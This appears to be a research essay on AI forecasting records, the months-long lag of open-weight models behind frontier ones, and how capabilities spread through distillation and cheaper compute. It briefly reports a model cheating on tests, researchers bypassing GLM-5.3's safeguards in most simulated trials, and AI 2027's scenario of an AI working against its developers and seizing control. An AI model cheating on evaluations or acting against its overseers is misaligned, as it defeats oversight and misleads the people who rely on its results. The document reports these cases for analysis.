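Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misunderstood how scores grow. Most tests follow an S-shaped curve, so going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

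This is easier to see in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On FrontierMath, going from 2% to 40.7% during 2025 multiplied the odds by about 34. Nine more months at that pace would have given 91%, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI had already announced o3 by the start of 2025, and o3 scored about 18.7% in Epoch AI's own test. From that starting score, the odds only tripled during 2025, and the same method predicts 61% for September 2026. Using the right curve would have improved Todd's forecast, but the prediction depends heavily on which starting score is used.

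The largest errors were about new mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

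### The *AI 2027* scenario

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because of the forecasting record of its first author, Daniel Kokotajlo. His 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, predicted $100 million training runs, limits on chip exports to China, and models that reason step by step before answering. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that "He got it all right", then lists some mistakes. The United States restricted chip exports in late 2022, rather than in mid-2024 as he predicted, and AI beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. The flood of AI propaganda he expected didn't appear. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also helped to write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but Kokotajlo's mixed record is still much better than most.

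*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and concentrates on AI that helps with AI research. During 2026 AI takes over much of its coding, while China's government combines the work of Chinese companies and later steals one of OpenBrain's models. In 2027 OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. Its staff then find signs that their newest AI is working against them, and from there the story has two endings. In one, the company races on, and AI takes control and kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer AI, which leaves a small group with enormous power.

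The AI 2027 scenario is unusually easy to check because it contains many predictions with numbers and dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each measure had moved with the pace the scenario predicted. In February they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of that pace.

The scenario's individual predictions varied in accuracy. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was on schedule according to the scenario's forecasting model, but only two-thirds as fast as the published curve, which contained a mistake.

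The overall figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Nearly half of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on schedule, so *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* averages within each subject first. This seems fair, since it gives the authors' own scenario a lower score than the 0.75 that comes from averaging the predictions directly.

They then used the pace to adjust the scenario's dates:

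new date = April 2025 + months in the scenario / pace

The table applies this formula, counting from full automation of coding in January 2027 to superintelligence at the end of that year.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

The method assumes that one pace applies to everything. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in chips and staff to slow. At a pace of 0.65, accounting for that slowdown moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

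In July they raised their estimate to about 0.75, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9. One reason was that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while *AI 2027* had predicted that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026. Valuations had also caught up by the spring, after rising less than half as fast as predicted.

But Lifland and colleagues also left the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the miss on SWE-bench, out of the August grading. Dropping predictions that newer ones have replaced makes sense, but part of the rise from 0.65 may come from this change in method. The scenario's biggest error was its prediction that the public would worry much more about AI than surveys show. China also doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects as predicted, and the leading American companies haven't secured their systems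 as well as OpenBrain did in the scenario.

Outsiders have graded the same results differently. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August 2025 came true about a month late. It counted an 82% score on SWE-bench Verified that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached by making many attempts at each problem and picking the best. A commenter argued that such scores shouldn't count, and that even if they did, progress had been a third slower than predicted. Nobody had set rules in advance for how to count multiple attempts, so neither side is clearly wrong.

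The forecasters had said that their median dates for AGI were later than the scenario's, so a pace below 1 doesn't mean that their forecasts failed. Scenarios built one step at a time also tend to be too fast. Suppose a story has ten independent steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking three. If the writer chooses the most likely length for each step, the story takes ten months. The average total is 18 months, and the chance that all ten steps take one month each is 0.6%.

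Second Thoughts, a blog about AI's effects, raised a more serious objection. The scenario's events of 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research, and in the February grading that speed-up was advancing at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo replied that the figure was low mostly because the authors had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, and that the help had since grown about as quickly as they expected. That is a good answer about growth, but progress is still behind the scenario's schedule on its most important measure.

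METR's November assessment suggests that this gap has narrowed. In the scenario, AI made research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. METR's estimate implies that by the autumn, AI was making overall progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. If METR is right, the actual speedup has passed the scenario's early-2026 level, though some months late.

Even a perfect record so far would be weak evidence about 2027. Second Thoughts notes that people who expect an explosion of progress and people who expect a slower, messier process make similar predictions until AI is close to AGI. Lifland partly disagrees and expects useful evidence earlier. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research are probably the best example, because sceptics of an intelligence explosion would expect the speedup to level off.

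### Predictions that came too early

Some famous forecasts, mostly by leaders of AI companies, have been wrong in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts by September and marked four as misses. Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei said AI would write 90% of code that year. In the fourth, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

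Only one of these forecasts came true. Eliezer Yudkowsky bet Paul Christiano that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard that year with 35 points out of 42.

One hit in five isn't a fair estimate of leaders' accuracy, because the site picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and relies on AI models to check its verdicts. Some misses were also close. AI was writing most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, but far less than 90% of all code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Altman may therefore have been about a year early for programmers and wrong about most other workers.

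Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders say will happen in six months takes six to 18 months. Tripling their AGI timelines on this basis would be risky. The rule comes from short forecasts about products and abilities that were already improving quickly, while reaching AGI in two or three years would also depend on problems that nobody has solved yet.

### Revenue, output and jobs

Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would worry. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Revenue was nearly double the forecast. The survey gave respondents an OpenAI revenue figure that was several months old, but this explains little of the error. Even if they had known that the true total at the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion and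 expected it to triple, they would have forecast $19 billion, whereas revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

The LEAP panel's superforecasters were also too low for 2026. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

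Forecasts of little effect on the economy were more accurate. Like most forecasters, Todd thought in early 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". He finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far. The revenue figures are compatible with this, because a hundred billion dollars is about 0.3% of US output and some of the money comes from abroad.

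People who predicted small effects deserve little credit, because predicting little change is usually safe. Their success also tells us little about AGI. AI got much better at reading scans, but Hinton's forecast still failed because hospitals kept needing radiologists. An AI could likewise become highly capable well before its effects appeared in GDP, and forecasters who expect AGI soon often expect this delay.

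### From proxies to AGI dates

Past forecasting errors support earlier AGI dates than people would choose by instinct. Researchers in 2022 and superforecasters in three exercises all underestimated AI progress, and the largest errors came from people who guessed by feel how far away a milestone was instead of extending a trend. The LEAP experts' AGI date of 2050 is somewhat suspect because the same panel badly underestimated AI's scores in mathematics and programming.

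It is hard to say how much earlier the dates should be. The arrival of reasoning models explains many of the misses since 2024, so those misses are not independent. Researchers also tend to build benchmarks for abilities that seem just out of reach, and companies then work on those abilities, so scores probably rise faster than AI's ability at unmeasured tasks. A forecaster whose date for FrontierMath was two years too late might have a date for AGI that is less than two years too late, or even too early.

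Epoch AI's survey found little difference in benchmark forecasting accuracy between people with short and long AGI timelines. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 had an average score of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and people who expected it later had +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so a difference this small could easily be chance. People with long timelines often accept that test scores will rise quickly, but doubt that the scores measure what AGI requires. This is the main disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, and grading forecasts of FrontierMath scores will not settle it.

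Some forecasts about more relevant milestones can be checked soon. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If none exists when 2028 begins, and there has been no deliberate slowdown, that would count against the project's method much more than a wrong guess about a test score, though it would not refute a forecast of 2029.

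## How far other developers are behind the leader

If one company builds a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, how soon a second company matches it depends partly on how far behind the others are now. Researchers usually measure this lag as the calendar time a follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. By most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were two to eight months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers. The leading closed developers were often within about two months of one another.

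### Measuring a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each major open-weight model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He then looked for the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high:

lag at release = date the follower's weights came out − date a closed model first reached that score

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open-weight model.

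A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better. If it brings out a model every four months, and each is two months behind on release, its lag swings between two and six months and averages four:

average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases

Release-day figures therefore make followers look closer to the leader than they usually are. The measured lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights, and counting from the launch would make the lag 52 days.

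The capability gap, the difference in ability at one moment, can grow while the lag in months stays the same. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, four months of progress added about 5 points before Anthropic's recent acceleration and adds nearly 10 now. A developer that stayed four months behind would now trail by about twice as many points.

### The main measurements

Several of the best-known open-weight models in Raschka's series were two to six months behind the leader when they were released. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Amazon Ergo, which became the best American open-weight model on 1 December, was 175 days behind the leader and about three months behind the best Chinese open-weight model. Access to American chips and staff therefore does not by itself keep a company close to the leader.

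Epoch AI calculated how far open models lagged behind closed ones on the ECI for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and got an average of four months. To allow for noise, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores. Epoch counts an open model as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and the average lag would be six months if Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score.

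The measured lag depends heavily on whether a near tie counts as catching up. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.00. Under the strict rule, GLM-5.1 had not caught up with GPT-5, so it was at least eight months behind. Under the generous rule, the two were level, and the lag began only later, when a model clearly better than GLM-5.1 came out.

Governments have also tested models from developers behind the leader, especially on hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports tests that put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

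The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that an AI has to attack from start to finish without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI trusts this result less because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether models that stall lack hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going.

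The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers more subjects. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind. CAISI estimates each model's ability with a formula much like the ECI's, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260:

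ratio of odds = 10^(460 / 400) ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance. By this measure, an eight-month gap amounts to a large difference in ability.

### One model, several lags

The same model can be two months behind on one test and eight months behind on another. The table also includes figures from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different Artificial Analysis index.

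| Measurement | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own comparison | About 2 months | 2 months or less (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Over 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 months | 6 months |

The gap can look smaller than it is, probably in part because developers tune their models to public tests and choose which results to publish. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing any results, and included some that developers can't practise on. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. The LessWrong post *How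 far behind are open models?* found a similar difference across 17 benchmarks, where open models lagged by roughly 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones.

That comparison may exaggerate the effect of tuning, because private tests can also involve different kinds of tasks. PortBench requires an AI to work through a whole project, and open models do worse on long tasks even when nobody has tuned them to a test. The newsletter Interconnects AI finds open models far behind on a few unusual tests but unexpectedly strong on many other obscure ones, which tuning alone would not explain. Epoch AI still thinks its own estimate of a four-month gap may be too low because of tuning.

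Old tests also stop showing differences between models once every good model gets nearly full marks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, slightly above the 95.0% scored by Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Someone who looked only at the mathematics scores could conclude that Z.ai was not behind.

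A gap reported as a percentage can also shrink without the follower catching up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. Suppose a leader always has three times the follower's odds of answering correctly. When the follower scores 50%, the leader scores 75%, a gap of 25 points. When the follower scores 90%, the leader scores 96%, a gap of only 6 points, even though the ratio of their odds hasn't changed. Percentages also don't give the lag in months.

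A developer can also deliberately make its model worse at something. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. In log-odds, the removal cancelled a little over a quarter of the improvement over that predecessor. A hacking test would therefore make Moonshot look further behind at building models than it is. The model may not stay worse at hacking, since someone with its weights and suitable data could probably restore some of the skill.

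Cheating can also distort scores. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model got some right answers by cheating. Closed models cheat too, so cheating biases the estimated lag between open and closed models only if evaluators catch it more often in one group than in the other.

Models of equal ability can differ in how useful they are to a customer. CAISI tests closed models with their filters turned off, but the public gets them with the filters on. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger, which may make up for part of the lag on tasks where one success is enough.

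### Closed rivals

Much less has been written about how far the closed developers trail one another, although they are the developers most likely to match the first AGI. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores allows a rough calculation. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Google DeepMind and OpenAI repeatedly overtook each other for the highest score. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both came out, with scores of 155.9 and 155.3.

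Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on 8 April, 62 days after those two models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 on 16 April, 56 days after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed that level. The uncertainty range for each score is about 12 points wide, so the differences are too small to say with confidence who was ahead. Still, the results suggest several companies were within about two months of the best released model.

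Measurements of released models can be wrong about the order of the closed developers as well as the distance between them. They wrongly put Anthropic two months behind in April because they left out Mythos Preview, which it had announced but wasn't selling to the public. Benchmark scores also may not reflect differences in ability at real work, as Epoch found when it gave Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra its own employees' tasks.

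### Whether the lag is shrinking

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, by the AI company Doubleword, extended a trend in one index to predict that open models would catch up with closed ones on that date. Raschka's calculation put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on that day.

Doubleword had reason to doubt its own prediction after repeating the analysis on 18 benchmarks, where the average lag stayed just under five months for the whole period. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, but it grew moderately on most of the other benchmarks. An index that weights coding heavily will therefore show followers catching up even if they are falling further behind on other tasks.

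Other measurements disagree about the direction too.

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Nearly 10 months (December 2024) | 2–3.5 months (by June 2026) |
| AISI, hacking | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (spring 2026) |
| Epoch AI, ECI | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Doubleword, 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months |

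The trend in the first row depends heavily on its starting point. The 10-month figure is for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, a month later, and the LessWrong comparison found the smallest lag around then. The lag therefore falls sharply if the trend starts in December 2024, but rises or stays flat if it starts in January 2025. In Raschka's figures, the lag for Chinese models falls from 130 days for R1 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024.

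The improvement that AISI found may not have lasted. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model 6–7 months behind on an index of hacking ability. It used a different method from AISI's, so the lag didn't necessarily grow, but the result makes it less likely that the lag is steadily shrinking. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

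Followers have probably nearly closed the gap in coding, while their overall lag seems to have varied between about three and eight months without a clear trend. Even a constant lag is impressive when the leader is accelerating, because followers have to speed up just as much to maintain it.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test case because Anthropic tried to delay the spread of its ability to build cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could build sophisticated attacks entirely on its own. It gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was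 unclear.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model released on 23 April, was close behind Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, it scored 70.5% on a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which measures how far an AI gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, it scored 41% to Mythos Preview's 57%. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public, with added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

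That month Andrew Strait, an AISI official, said that open models might be five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Counted from April, his estimate implied that an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between September and November.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July, was the first serious candidate to catch up with the leader, but it fell short. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 at building the visible parts of websites. But a week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that it was well behind the best models at hacking. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did on about half of the 41 tasks. It completed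 "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it six or seven times.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

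By Anthropic's account, the ability went from a restricted closed model to a free download in four to five months, slightly faster than Strait's estimate implied. Counted from the release of Fable 5, it took less than three months. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because Z.ai is a competitor and the result supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. CAISI had separately found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, which is a weaker claim than matching Mythos.

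Epoch AI's estimate of a 6–7 month lag is less favourable to GLM-5.3. If the lag is measured from the model's release, the estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of about February, before Mythos Preview. Both results can be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building attacks and weaker at other kinds of hacking.

GLM-5.3 was dangerous even without matching Mythos Preview at everything. Epoch AI reported in October that the model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. By then, Project Glasswing's members had used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

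## How capabilities pass from one developer to another

To match a leading model, a developer needs know-how, data, staff and chips. It can get some of these from the leader, openly or otherwise, but rarely all of them, and chips are usually the hardest to get. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

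Learning from others closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new paper makes everybody's training three times as efficient, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Developers who start from the same published research sometimes arrive at the same idea. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer while they answer, so DeepSeek already had most of what it needed.

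DeepSeek still had to do a lot of work. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started from its own base model, V3. A first version reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on a selection of good answers and used more reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

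It is hard to tell how much of this was independent discovery. Once o1 was out, every developer knew the approach worked, so spending money on it was much safer. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement, though this is hearsay.

The 130 days also make DeepSeek look closer than it was. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and R1 wasn't quite as good. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

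Copying reasoning in a narrow field was far cheaper. A commenter on the post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”...* describes a small model that became competitive at high-school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training but remained terrible at everything else.

Developers with few chips have a reason to look for efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found some good ones, including a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. But testing an idea in a large model takes a lot of compute. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Independent discovery therefore probably favours the leaders, if it favours anyone.

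### Papers, products and people

A follower can sometimes rebuild a system from very little information. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of the design. DeepMind did not publish the full details until the day the team published its own system. Epoch AI reports that RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used roughly half the training compute.

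People who change employer can bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, for example. But researchers also move to the leading developers, which pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Nobody seems to have measured how much a particular move shortened a developer's lag behind the leaders.

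Even a follower that learned the leader's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. In practice, followers also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying hasn't removed the need for research. Leaders also read the followers' papers and study their open models. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

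### Falling cost

Better methods make existing capabilities cheaper to reproduce. The compute needed to reach a fixed level falls like this:

compute needed after t years = compute needed now / (yearly efficiency gain)^t

If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two years. The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), is slightly less favourable to developers trying to catch up. It combines one estimate for running models with three for training them and gets a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, which means the same model would take 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in two years.

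Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level might fall 60-fold a year.

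| Estimate | Yearly gain | Compute needed after two years | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 25 months |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | 2.5-fold (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 30 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | 10²⁵ | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ | 7 months |

The estimates differ so much partly because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use. Better training data may also account for much of the gain. If some of those data came from a stronger model, the follower's total leaves out the compute used to train that model, so an estimate of very fast progress may partly reflect distillation. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models also find very fast progress.

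Small developers may gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. These were the switch to the Transformer (the network design that nearly all language models now use) and a better balance between model size and training data. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of better algorithms brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips. However, the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, so they are weak evidence about runs a hundred million times larger.

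Cheaper chips also help. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. Combined with a 2.5-fold annual efficiency gain, that would cut the cost of a $1 billion training run to about $70 million in two years. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but better methods and data make it far better on MMLU.

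The leader keeps advancing while followers work to match its earlier models. Training compute for leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a leader on that trend would be using 25 times as much after two years. Falling costs therefore let followers reach a fixed level of capability but don't necessarily bring them closer to the leader. A fixed level may still be enough for a capability to be dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers could eventually train catastrophically dangerous models on computer clusters too small for governments to monitor.

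### What distillation copies

A follower distils a stronger model by asking it many questions and training on the answers. The follower still needs a base model and chips, but it doesn't have to discover for itself how to produce good answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it was trained to imitate and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

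DeepSeek distilled R1 into several models from the Qwen2.5 family, which Alibaba had released. It used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a science test.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
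| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation seems to copy a well-defined skill much better than broad knowledge. OpenAI's "mini" models, smaller versions of its main ones, are also often worse at recalling facts.

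Distillation also can't easily replace the large-scale reinforcement learning that a model usually needs to work well in many different settings. The follower has to build the training tasks and run the training itself. Given these limits, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but doesn't eliminate it.

### What American companies alleged in 2026

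In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. The token figures below assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, as the researcher Nathan Lambert suggested.

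| Company | Alleged exchanges | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding, tool use |

These amounts make distillation a much better explanation for MiniMax's progress than for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's alleged total is less than half the amount it used to distil R1 into Qwen, although in some of the exchanges Claude graded answers for reinforcement learning, which may be worth more per token. Copying can also start soon after a model is released. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

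OpenAI also told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo in April described "industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that Anthropic in June accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest such campaign against it so far, and that OpenAI made a similar charge against Moonshot on 30 September.

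The US government made the broadest claim in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

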